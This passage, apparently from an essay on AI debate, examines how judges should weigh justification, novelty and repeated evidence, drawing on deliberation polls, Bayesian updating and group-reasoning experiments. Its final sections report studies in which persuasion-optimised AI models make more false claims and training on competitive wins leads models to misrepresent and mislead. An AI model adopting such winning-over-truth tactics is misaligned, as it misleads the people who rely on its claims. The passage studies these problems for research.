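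A debater can use this trick to defend any claim, by asserting something stronger that implies it. Inventing a survey works even better, because a survey looks like independent evidence. The poll rubric ranks the counterexample above both, but only because the counterexample names an example, and the rubric ranks the anecdote even higher. Checked support is the only measure in the table that puts the counterexample alone at the top.

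These cases are meant to show that the measures can give different results, so they don't show how often that happens in real discussions. People who give examples may tend to have better reasons. If so, the poll rubric would be a rough guide to sufficient support among citizens who say what they believe, but a much worse one among debaters who know that giving examples helps them win.

### How far raters agree

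Even a good definition is of limited use if people apply it differently. Gelauff and colleagues had eight research assistants apply the poll rubric to 30 statements from *Shaping Our Future*. Their agreement on justification was 0.519 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would give. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about one point on the five-point scale, a fairly large spread for a question as simple as whether a statement contains an example. They agreed slightly less on novelty (0.449).

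GPT-4's score was closer to the average human rating, more often than not, than a single research assistant's was, though the average of two assistants did better than GPT-4 on justification. GPT-4 was also stricter, with a mean of 2.50 against the assistants' 3.14, but a constant gap wouldn't affect the regression, which depends on differences between rooms. The test shows that GPT-4 applies the rubric about as well as a research assistant, but not that the rubric identifies good arguments, because the assistants were rating agreement with the same sentence.

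Random errors in the scores don't seriously threaten the poll result, because they partly cancel out within a discussion and what remains would usually hide an effect. Systematic errors are more worrying. Someone who speaks for longer has more room for an anecdote, and the regression adjusts for the number of statements but not their length, so some of the apparent effect of justification could come from longer speeches.

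People have sometimes agreed more closely when using the Discourse Quality Index. Two of its creators gave the same level of justification to 73% of 56 parliamentary speeches, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.615. Westwood reports a higher figure for his coders, 0.83, on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. For both statistics, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports lower agreement among the three experts who scored the arguments in Wachsmuth and colleagues' collection, with alphas ranging from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality.

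Recent language models still agree little on how well justified a statement is. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, score 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. The models' agreement (alpha) on the index's level of justification was 0.08, barely better than chance. With a new set of categories that a model wrote from the academic literature, alpha rose only to 0.20 for justification, compared with 0.79 for respect and civility. The models agreed most overall on sets of categories drawn from the transcripts, but none of those sets included the level of justification.

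Long passages were probably part of the problem. Each score covered up to 1,500 words, and half the speaking turns in these meetings had ten words or fewer, so a model had to sum up many speakers in one number. But agreement was also poor on much shorter texts. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-sol play groups of Korean citizens who debated policy in turns of two to four sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 630 of these turns, and their weighted kappa was 0.66 for respect but only 0.27 for justification.

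Two of the researchers scored 105 of the turns themselves, using the same written instructions, and agreed even less, with a kappa of 0.19. One gave an average of 1.36 out of 3 and the other 2.39. The first thought the typical turn contained little more than an unconnected reason, while the second thought it contained at least one complete argument.

Westwood's coders may have done so much better because about a quarter of the statements in his poll contained no reason at all, which is easy to spot. GPT-6-sol probably gave some reason in nearly every turn, so raters had to distinguish better reasons from worse ones. If this is right, raters can often agree on whether a speaker has given a reason but find it much harder to agree on how good it is.

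Jang and colleagues report two other results that should worry anyone planning to use such scores in a debate. GPT-6-sol rated the justification in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while the two other models gave it 1.95. When the simulated citizens could see only their own earlier turns, and so had nobody to answer, their justification score rose from 1.95 to 2.15. The scale evidently doesn't require speakers to answer objections, which is much of a debater's job.

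Comparing two arguments may be easier than scoring each on its own. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), models compare pairs of arguments on the same topic for cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. A debate judge similarly chooses between two sides, but the better argument may still be too weak to justify much confidence. The Discourse Quality Index has a similar limitation. Bächtiger and Lindell quote the political theorist John Dryzek's remark that it is "just a comparative measure", with no level that counts as good enough.

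Shizgal and colleagues stress that agreement is not the same as validity, so better agreement wouldn't settle the matter. Six models trained on no text about live-bearing snakes could all agree that the invented survey was an excellent reason.

### What a debate judge needs

In the poll studies, Goyal and colleagues measured whether speakers gave examples, and Westwood measured whether they gave any reason. Participants may have responded to the quality of this support, not just its presence. They had briefing documents and could question experts, so they could test some of what they heard, and perhaps the examples that moved them were also good reasons. But neither study's scores depend on whether the examples or reasons were true.

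A debate judge needs support that has been checked, and the reasons must be both true and sufficient. A debater with the wrong answer can always produce an anecdote or find a premise strong enough to imply its conclusion, but a false premise will fail a competent check. The debater may still offer true premises, such as the fusion machine's net loss of energy, so the judge also has to confirm that they are relevant to the claim.

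A judge who could check everything would hardly need a debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, verified quotations establish that a sentence appears in the story, but the judge still has to decide whether it supports the answer or misleads out of context. The judge in the fusion debate doesn't even have verified quotations, so they have to settle for a reason that would be sufficient if true, together with some indication that it would survive a check, such as the opponent's failure to rebut it.

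## Novelty and how far a statement should move a judge

A judge has no cause to move on hearing a reason they have already taken into account, even if it is true and sufficient. Novelty therefore matters, but people use the word "novelty" for at least three different things.

A statement is new to the transcript if nobody in the debate has made the point yet. It is new to the judge if the judge had not yet taken it into account. It is original if few people would have thought of it. In the fusion debate, the neutron counts are new to the transcript when the first debater brings them up in the last round. They are also new to a judge who knows little physics, though not to a physicist. They aren't original, since physicists have used neutrons to detect fusion for decades.

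Goyal and colleagues say their novelty score measures new information relative to what the group had already said, but the rubric's wording, "novel ideas, perspectives, or solutions", sounds more like originality. GPT-4 had the earlier statements and could detect a repeated point, but it had no information about what participants had read beforehand or already knew. Nobody measured whether a statement was new to the people listening, which is the kind of novelty that matters for a judge.

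### Odds and likelihood ratios

Probability theory has a standard rule for changing one's mind on new evidence, known as Bayesian updating. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and 80% to odds of 4 to 1, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. To update, one multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

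likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a judge is undecided about whether the fusion machine set its record, and a debater quotes a newspaper report that it did. The judge thinks there was an 80% chance of such a report if the record was real and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and the judge should now be 80% confident that the record was real.

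In the next round the debater quotes a second newspaper, which copied the story from the first. Once the first report existed, the copy would have appeared whether or not the record was real, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge should stay at 80%. A judge who treats the copy as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and reaches 94%. The opponent then produces new evidence that is three times as likely if the record was not real, so its likelihood ratio is 1/3.

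| | Judge who counts the report once | Judge who counts it twice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| After the first report | 4 to 1 (80%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| After the copy | 4 to 1 (80%) | 16 to 1 (94%) |
| After the contrary evidence | 4 to 3 (57%) | 16 to 3 (84%) |

The contrary evidence divides both judges' odds by three, so it doesn't correct the mistake. The first judge is now close to undecided, while the second still looks fairly sure.

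In general, a statement counts only for what it adds to everything the judge has already heard, so both probabilities in its likelihood ratio have to assume the earlier evidence. This rule also covers cases between a pure copy and a fresh investigation. If the second newspaper made a few calls before printing the story, it might have printed it 90% of the time if the record was real and 60% if it wasn't. The ratio is then 1.5, and the judge should go from 80% to 86%. If the second newspaper investigated independently and was as reliable as the first, the ratio is the full 4, and the judge should go from 80% to 94%.

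The second newspaper might print the same words in all three cases, so a rater who looked only at the transcript would give its report a low novelty score each time. But in one case the report is independent confirmation, which is new evidence even though it repeats the content of the first report, and it deserves as much weight as the first.

These numbers are invented, and critics of the Bayesian approach object that people can rarely put exact figures on such things. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, reply that rough categories are often enough, and that one can check how much the precision matters. It matters little for comparing the judges in this example, because the second judge, who counts the report twice, is too confident whether the report's likelihood ratio is 2, 4 or 8. With a ratio of 2, the first judge would reach 67% and the second 80%.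 With a ratio of 8, they would reach 89% and 98%.

### Newness and support do different jobs

Hahn and Oaksford distinguish how convinced an argument leaves someone from how much it changes their mind. They call the amount of change the argument's force, and the likelihood ratio is one way to measure it. A judge who starts at 20% and hears the newspaper report should end at 50%, while one who starts at 50% should end at 80%. These judges disagree about the conclusion, but they can agree about how strong the argument was.

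The distinction also explains what is wrong with the argument "God exists, because God exists". It is deductively valid, which has long puzzled philosophers who wanted to call it a bad argument. On the Bayesian account, it is bad because it changes nobody's mind, since anyone who accepts the premise already accepts the conclusion.

Evidential weight, meaning how far a statement should move a rational judge given everything already heard, therefore depends on both newness and support, so the judge should consider both. If a statement adds nothing to what the judge has taken into account, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not move the judge, however good the reason was the first time. If it does add something, the ratio depends on how well the addition supports the claim.

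An ideal Bayesian judge would already believe everything that follows from their other beliefs. Hahn and Oaksford accept that a rational agent is committed to such consequences even without having thought of them. Real people miss some of these consequences. The participants who pointed out that the cost of living varies within a state were probably connecting a familiar fact to a proposal that others had considered without it. For a real judge, such a connection counts as new, and so does a reminder of something the judge had forgotten.

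A judge also has to consider who is speaking. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that traditional ways of evaluating arguments leave out the source's reliability, while the Bayesian approach can include it. The judge hears a debater say that the 59 megajoules came from the heating equipment. If that were true, it would be strong evidence against the record. But a debater who has to defend the false statement would probably say this whether or not it was true, so the bare assertion has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The assertion is new and would be a sufficient reason if true, but it should hardly move the judge until something makes it harder to say falsely, such as a verified quotation or an opponent who can answer.

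### The case for discounting new claims

A debater can exploit the order of speaking. Suppose the debater with the false answer saves the claim about the heating equipment for the last turn. The opponent cannot reply, and the judge may take the lack of a reply as a concession.

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is right because nobody has shown it to be wrong. Hahn and Oaksford show that such arguments can be good or bad, depending on how well someone looked for evidence against the claim. "Drug A is not toxic because no toxic effects were observed" is a reasonable argument if the researchers ran tests that would have revealed toxic effects. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a poor one, partly because nobody has a test that would reliably detect the absence of ghosts.

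A debate tests a claim by giving the opponent a chance to reply. Suppose an opponent with a turn left rebuts a false claim 90% of the time and leaves a true claim unanswered 70% of the time. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.1 = 7 in favour of the claim. If the opponent has no turns left, they are silent whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1. The judge should give such a claim only as much weight as they would in a consultancy, where there is no opponent.

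New claims can also distract the judge. A debater might mention that the fusion machine drew part of its power from two giant flywheels. This is true, and few laypeople would expect it. But if the judge thought there was a 1% chance of hearing it whether or not the record was real, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change the judge's odds. The newspaper report was much less surprising, but it should have multiplied those odds by 4.

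It is easy to mistake surprising evidence for strong evidence, because strong evidence for a claim must be improbable if the claim is false. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 has at most a 1% chance of appearing in that case. So people who doubt a claim will be surprised by strong evidence for it, and may come to treat surprise itself as a sign of strength, without asking whether the evidence would have been just as surprising if the claim were true.

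A debater with the wrong answer can also keep inventing claims, while an honest opponent is limited to the facts and needs time to refute each one. A judge who rewards novelty would encourage debaters to change the subject whenever they are losing.

These are good reasons to be careful with new claims, which are often untested, but a judge should discount a claim only for being untested, not for being new. A judge with little time might do reasonably well by ignoring anything that first appears in the last round, but that rule will often punish the debater who is right, because a rebuttal has to come after the claim it rebuts. In the fusion debate, the neutron counts first appear in the last round, and they are the best evidence either side offers. The late claim about the heating equipment deserves less weight because nobody has had a chance to test it. It would deserve more if it had been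 made in an opening statement and the opponent had failed to answer it in two rounds.

### When new arguments persuade people

Psychologists have also studied how people actually respond to new arguments, largely to explain group polarization, in which members of a group often come out of a discussion with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. According to persuasive arguments theory, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, this happens because people hear arguments in the discussion that they had not considered. In a group that already leans towards one view, most of those arguments will support it.

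Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, tested what makes such arguments persuasive. They defined novelty as how far a message contains arguments that the listener is unlikely to have considered already. They assumed that an argument has to be acceptable to change anyone's attitude, so they expected novelty to matter most among arguments that people found valid. Their material came from choice dilemmas, short stories in which somebody has to decide between a safe option and a risky one.

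In the first study, people found valid, novel arguments more persuasive than arguments that were valid but obvious or novel but invalid. In the second, participants read samples of valid arguments, and their attitudes moved in the direction favoured by the novel arguments rather than the familiar ones.

This roughly fits the likelihood ratio, since neither newness nor validity was enough without the other. However, "valid" here means that people rated the argument as valid, which is weaker than checked support, so a debater's plausible invention would probably count as both valid and novel. The first study also measured how persuasive people thought the arguments were, which may differ from how much the arguments would have changed their views.

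Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) found that polarization depends on more than new arguments. They varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. Repeated expression made attitudes more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. A rational listener would ignore such repetition unless it added independent evidence or reminded them of something.

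### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, the economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) built a mathematical model of a similar mistake. People in the model fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. A person's influence on the group therefore depends on their connections as well as their accuracy, because others hear a well-connected person's opinion from several acquaintances, each of whom seems to confirm it.

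In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) tested whether people make this mistake. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more the closer they came. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was noisy but right on average. The control group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and the reports of three intermediaries, which had averaged A's estimate with B's, C's and D's respectively. The instructions explained this in detail, and participants had to calculate some of the reports themselves before they began.

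In one round the container held 10 items and the computers estimated 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The intermediaries reported 10.5, 11 and 6, each the average of A's 12 and one other estimate. A participant who remembered that A's 12 was part of every report could recover the other estimates (2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9, and so on) and also get 7.75. A participant who averaged the four visible numbers (12, 10.5, 11 and 6) would get 9.88, because A's estimate would then have 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

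The median answer was 7.95 in the control group and 9.2 in the group with overlapping reports. In this round the mistake happened to bring people closer to the true number, but over the whole experiment it cost them money. The groups differed in the predicted direction in all ten rounds, and the difference was significant in nine. Tripling the reward for accuracy did not reduce the mistake. Participants also made it in a more familiar setting, when estimating German economic growth from two newspaper articles whose forecasts overlapped.

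Enke and Zimmermann later repeated the main comparison with more participants. In the appendix to the published paper, they measure the mistake on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the control group, and people did not improve over the ten rounds. Individuals differed widely, and some made almost no mistake. In a less complex version of the task the median fell to 0.00, so people can evidently allow for overlap when it is simple enough to notice. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) accordingly make complexity central to their explanation.

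A judge would probably notice if a debater quoted the same sentence twice, but would find it harder to notice that a press release, a newspaper article and an encyclopedia entry all go back to one announcement. A debater could cite all three without saying anything false. The opponent can correct this by pointing out the common source. That reply adds no fact about fusion, but it gives the judge new information about the evidence, which now counts as one report instead of three, and this may change the verdict.

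### Repetition without new evidence

People in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment misjudged how much information they had. Repetition can also make a statement seem truer when nobody could mistake the repetition for further evidence. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements, many of which they cannot know to be true or false. Later they judge the truth of a second list that mixes some of these statements with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, which is called the illusory truth effect.

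The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* notes that a coherent argument is also easier to follow than an incoherent one, so ease can be a useful sign. But people often can't tell where the feeling of ease comes from.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect. The effect did not differ significantly between true and false statements, or between statements repeated word for word and those rephrased. A debater who rephrases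 the same point each round could therefore also benefit from repetition, although only 16 of the 366 effect sizes came from rephrased statements.

Some results are more encouraging for debate. When participants judged whether statements were true on first reading them, the repetition effect was only 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. The effect was 0.42 when they did an unrelated task during the first reading and 0.47 when they just read. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Specific signs that a statement was false, such as feedback or an unreliable source, reversed the effect on average, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

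A debate judge is trying from the start to work out what is true, and in Michael and colleagues' experiment the judge also had to state probabilities as the debate went on. This may protect judges from some of the effect of repetition. But the protection seems to fade within days, and most of the experiments on repetition used isolated trivia instead of arguments with an opponent. It is therefore unclear how much repetition would affect a verdict. The evidence is also about people, and machine judges may respond differently to old and new content.

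### Why novelty may have made no difference in the poll

These findings make the result from *Shaping Our Future* look odd. Vinokur and Burnstein found that new arguments moved people more than familiar ones, yet novelty made no detectable difference in the poll. Novelty may matter little in a long political discussion, or the estimate may be too imprecise to show its effect, but there are also several other possible explanations.

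New and repeated statements may both have persuaded people. A new argument gives listeners something to think about, while a repeated one is more persuasive because it is familiar and seems widely shared. If these two effects were about equally strong, opinions would change no more in rooms with more novelty than in rooms with less, even though novelty influenced some listeners.

Novelty may also have mattered only for good arguments. Goyal and colleagues' regression does not test whether novelty matters more when justification is high, as Vinokur and Burnstein's results suggest. The researchers could test this by adding the product of support, novelty and justification. But a room could have high average novelty and justification without any statement that was both novel and well justified, so scoring the combination for each statement would be better.

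Novelty scores varied less than justification scores, which made any effect of novelty harder to detect. In the three events that Gelauff and colleagues analysed, including *Shaping Our Future*, the standard deviation across statements was 0.96 for novelty and 1.36 for justification. The researchers had also removed every statement with fewer than 100 characters. This sensibly excluded technical questions and transcription errors, but it must also have excluded many remarks like "I agree with that", which are the clearest examples of saying nothing new.

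The most interesting explanation is that participants already knew many of the arguments. The organisers had sent out a briefing, and during the discussion the platform displayed key arguments for and against each proposal on participants' screens. The first person to read one of these aloud would have added something new to the transcript, and GPT-4 might have given it a high score for novelty, even though everyone in the room could already see it. If the briefing had covered the main points, much of what GPT-4 counted as new would have been familiar to the listeners and would have given a rational listener no reason to change their opinion.

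The shared briefing also makes double counting possible. When five participants make the same argument from the same document, a listener who counts them as five independent opinions is making the mistake that Enke and Zimmermann found. They suggest that this mistake might explain some group polarization, since members of a group often start from the same information and then treat each other's views as separate evidence.

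Personal examples are different, because nobody could have read them in the briefing. A participant's account of living on the minimum wage is new to the listeners even if the general point about the cost of living is familiar. GPT-4 might score such a statement low on novelty because it introduces no new idea, but high on justification because it is an anecdote. Some of the apparent effect of justification may therefore come from newness to the listener. Researchers could test this by comparing each statement with the briefing and the arguments on the screen, as well as with what people had already said.

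## Does the finding carry over to debate judges?

A debate judge could conclude from the poll that well-justified statements should change their mind, and that whether the statements are new matters less. The argument from the poll to this conclusion has five premises.

1. People in the poll moved further towards the view expressed in discussion where speakers gave reasons.
2. This movement improved their opinions.
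3. Reasons among citizens discussing policy are the same kind of thing as reasons in a debate over a factual answer.
4. Statements that seem justified tend to be right even when the speakers gain by winning.
5. A regularity in how people do change their minds is a guide to how a judge should.

### Did reasons move people?

The first premise is plausible but unproven. Goyal and colleagues found the pattern even among people who only listened, but those listeners may have been in rooms where people were more engaged. The "reasons" were also mostly examples and anecdotes. The rest of the argument is still worth testing, because a better poll could settle this premise without affecting the other four.

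### Did the movement improve their opinions?

There is no known correct answer to whether the United States should tax large fortunes, so the poll can't show that people's opinions improved. Goyal and colleagues suggest that when deliberation changes who agrees with whom, people may have genuinely reconsidered their views. Perhaps they did, but if people had filled in the second survey at random, who agrees with whom would have changed even more.

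A defender of the argument could say that people are generally good at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so whatever moved them was probably an improvement. Psychologists can test this with puzzles that have a correct answer. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 42 students in Paris three such puzzles. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

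After answering, each student read an earlier participant's argument and could then change their answer. Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one 40 times and switched 18 times (45%). Students with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one 35 times and never switched.

The researchers matched the arguments for length and for the number of clauses and connectives. The argument for 10 cents also included a reason, that the bat costs a dollar and the total is $1.10. Both sides had stated support, so a rater who looked only at whether the speaker had given a reason would have scored them equally. The students evidently responded to more than stated support. They could do the sum themselves, so they had checked support.

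A second experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is somebody married looking at somebody unmarried? Most people answer that one can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married. The answer is yes either way, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched after reading one argument for the right one, and 62 of these could then explain why it was right. None of the 19 people who had understood the puzzle from the start gave up their answer.

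The researchers also tested whether the argument had persuaded people merely by sounding clever. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which depends on whether Linda is married. They then showed people the same arguments, and only 1 of the 26 who had answered correctly was persuaded.

One version of the experiment resembles a very short debate, because everyone read two short paragraphs, one arguing for each side. Before reading them, 5 of the 55 people in the analysis (9%) had the right answer for the right reason. Afterwards, 21 more had adopted it and nobody had abandoned it, which raised the share to 47%. That is a large improvement, but more than half of these judges still reached the wrong verdict.

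These experiments support the claim that people improve when good reasons move them, but they don't support caring less about novelty. The argument for 5 cents was presumably new to someone who answered "10 cents", while someone who answered "5 cents" had probably already considered 10 and rejected it. An argument's novelty to the listener therefore predicts much the same pattern as its quality. The changed Linda puzzle helps to separate the two. Its argument was presumably just as new to those readers but no longer valid, and it failed, so people needed an argument that was good as well as new to them.

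### Why groups do better than individuals

People also do better on such puzzles when they can talk. Trouche and colleagues had students in Switzerland solve the puzzle about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in the analysis that started with at least one correct member reached the correct answer, including five in which one person had to convince everyone else. When the students worked alone again afterwards, 39% solved two further puzzles. They couldn't have done this just by repeating "yes", because the answer to one of the puzzles was "cannot be determined".

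Other experiments have found similar gains. In the Wason selection task, people have to work out which cards to turn over to test a rule. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* lists three studies in which 9%, 9% and 20% of people solved it alone, compared with 70%, 50% and 63% in groups. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the correct answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

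The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a general explanation for these results. They think reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments, and that people are much better at judging others' arguments than at producing their own. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), they call the reasons people produce "biased and lazy" and say people evaluate others' reasons in a "much more objective and demanding" way. Mercier argues that debate and conflict improve outcomes because people then spend more of their effort evaluating arguments.

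This is good news for AI debate because a judge has to evaluate arguments, not produce them, and if Mercier and Sperber are right, evaluation is the part of reasoning that people do well. The evidence also extends beyond puzzles. *Thinking together*, a study of how group argument helps people recognise fake news, cites earlier work in which discussion improved lie detection, medical diagnosis and forecasts of political and economic events.

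But groups don't always choose the better argument. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer. Of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong, 7 adopted the wrong answer. In another experiment, people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they weren't sure of it.

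Trouche and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with ten-year-olds. On two of three arithmetic problems, a correct child nearly always convinced the group, but on the third this happened in only 8 of 13 groups, and confidence seemed to matter about as much as being right. So there is decent evidence that reasons improve people's answers, but the effect depends on the problem, and the evidence comes mostly from problems that people can solve with the information in front of them.

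### Reasons about policy and reasons about facts

The third premise, that citizens' reasons are like debaters' reasons, looks doubtful at first because policy depends on values. One proposal in *Shaping Our Future* was to let the communities most vulnerable to climate change choose the projects of a proposed Civilian Climate Corps. If one participant describes what a flood did to their town, another can believe every word and still think engineers should choose the projects. In the fusion debate, by contrast, the neutron counts are evidence of fusion whatever the judge's values.

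However, much of what people say about policy is factual. For example, businesses either would or would not move to places with a lower minimum wage, and a participant who changes their mind on learning the answer is updating in the ordinary sense. Citizens offer each other both evidence and appeals to values, and a debate judge could learn from how they treat the evidence.

Whether the listener can test the reason matters more. Researchers who study groups distinguish problems whose answer one person can demonstrate to another from problems that call for judgement. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* describes the finding known as "truth wins", in which one correct member convinces a mistaken majority. This happens when the members share enough concepts for the answer to be proved to them, and the correct member has the ability,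 motivation and time to prove it.

The pattern is different for perceptual and general-knowledge questions. According to research that Trouche and colleagues cite, adding up the group members' initial answers, weighted by each person's confidence, reproduces the outcome of a discussion fairly well. This suggests that the arguments have little effect on the outcome.

For most laypeople, the fusion debate is roughly a question of general knowledge. It has a correct answer, like the bat-and-ball problem, and a physicist could perhaps demonstrate that answer to another physicist. But a lay judge can't inspect the neutron counts and might not understand them anyway.

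Discussion can make people's answers worse when they lack the key concept. Trouche and colleagues discuss a study in which 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after discussing it. The problem required them to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, meaning how fast something turns, and they had presumably never learned the difference. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who convinced the others may have had sensible arguments for the wrong answer. A judge who is less capable than the debaters will often be in the same position as these children, even when neither debater uses obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are too well hidden for the opponent to point out.

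So the third premise is partly true. Reasons about policy and reasons about facts overlap a good deal, but a reason the listener can test works very differently from one they must take on trust. The puzzle experiments used reasons people can test, while debate is largely for questions where the judge can't test everything.

### When speakers gain by winning

The people who wrote the arguments used by Trouche and colleagues were trying to solve a puzzle. Those who defended 10 cents believed it, and nobody paid them to make it convincing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that group discussion helps when people disagree but have "common incentives". Debaters have opposite incentives. Goyal and colleagues list adversarial settings among those that future work should examine.

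*Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* also starts from the expectation that correct answers come with better arguments, at least when people have all the relevant evidence. That condition may not hold in debate, because a debater who wants to win chooses which evidence the judge sees.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, most of which were used to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the AI systems made, and validated its ratings against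 those of professional fact-checkers.

The models received one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Telling them to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked worse than the simple instruction. The researchers call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points. Across all the conditions they tried, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in how persuasive the models were.

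People were therefore moved by stated support, much as in the poll, though this time the support was facts instead of anecdotes. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was given the instruction about facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another.

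The researchers also estimated what would happen if one combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

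The last row follows from the two above it. A listener in the most persuasive condition would hear roughly seven times as many false claims and about three times as many true ones (15.5 instead of 4.7).

The findings don't show that falsehoods are especially persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of saying more. The findings still undermine the fourth premise, because if true and false claims persuade people about equally well, a statement's persuasiveness is no sign that it is true.

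These models had no opponent, so the conversations were more like consultancy than debate. Most of the models' claims were also accurate (81% overall), and a political position has no answer key, so nobody can say that the listeners ended up with the wrong view. The study shows that people don't filter out false claims very well on their own, but not how well they would do if somebody pointed out the false ones.

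A later study suggests that a large part of the advantage comes from writing more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, and the debaters 54. When the researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared against debaters who had since received further coaching (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

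The coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness didn't rise significantly. This isn't very surprising, because at 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would add about half a point, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

In an AI debate, both sides can write equally fast and usually have the same word limit, so neither gets this advantage automatically. But a debater can still fill a 100-word limit with false claims as easily as with true ones.

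### Competition without rebuttal

Training could make matters worse, because it rewards whatever wins. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a simulated audience of 20 personas compared two messages and chose one, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. They then checked for five kinds of bad behaviour, such as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation. The behaviour became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons (five behaviours, two models and two training methods), even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

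Misrepresentation rates were mostly low. In one model's sales pitches, for instance, the rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, and the other model's social media posts became more accurate. Still, the set-up is instructive because the audience compared two competing messages, as a debate judge does. Unlike debaters, the writers couldn't point out what was false in each other's messages, and competition without such rebuttal evidently doesn't keep speakers honest.

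In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an older paper often cited on this question, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training models on human ratings. Their model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. It had learned to argue by imitating debates that Michael and colleagues collected. The researchers then trained it to score highly with a reward model, a second AI system that stands in for human raters.

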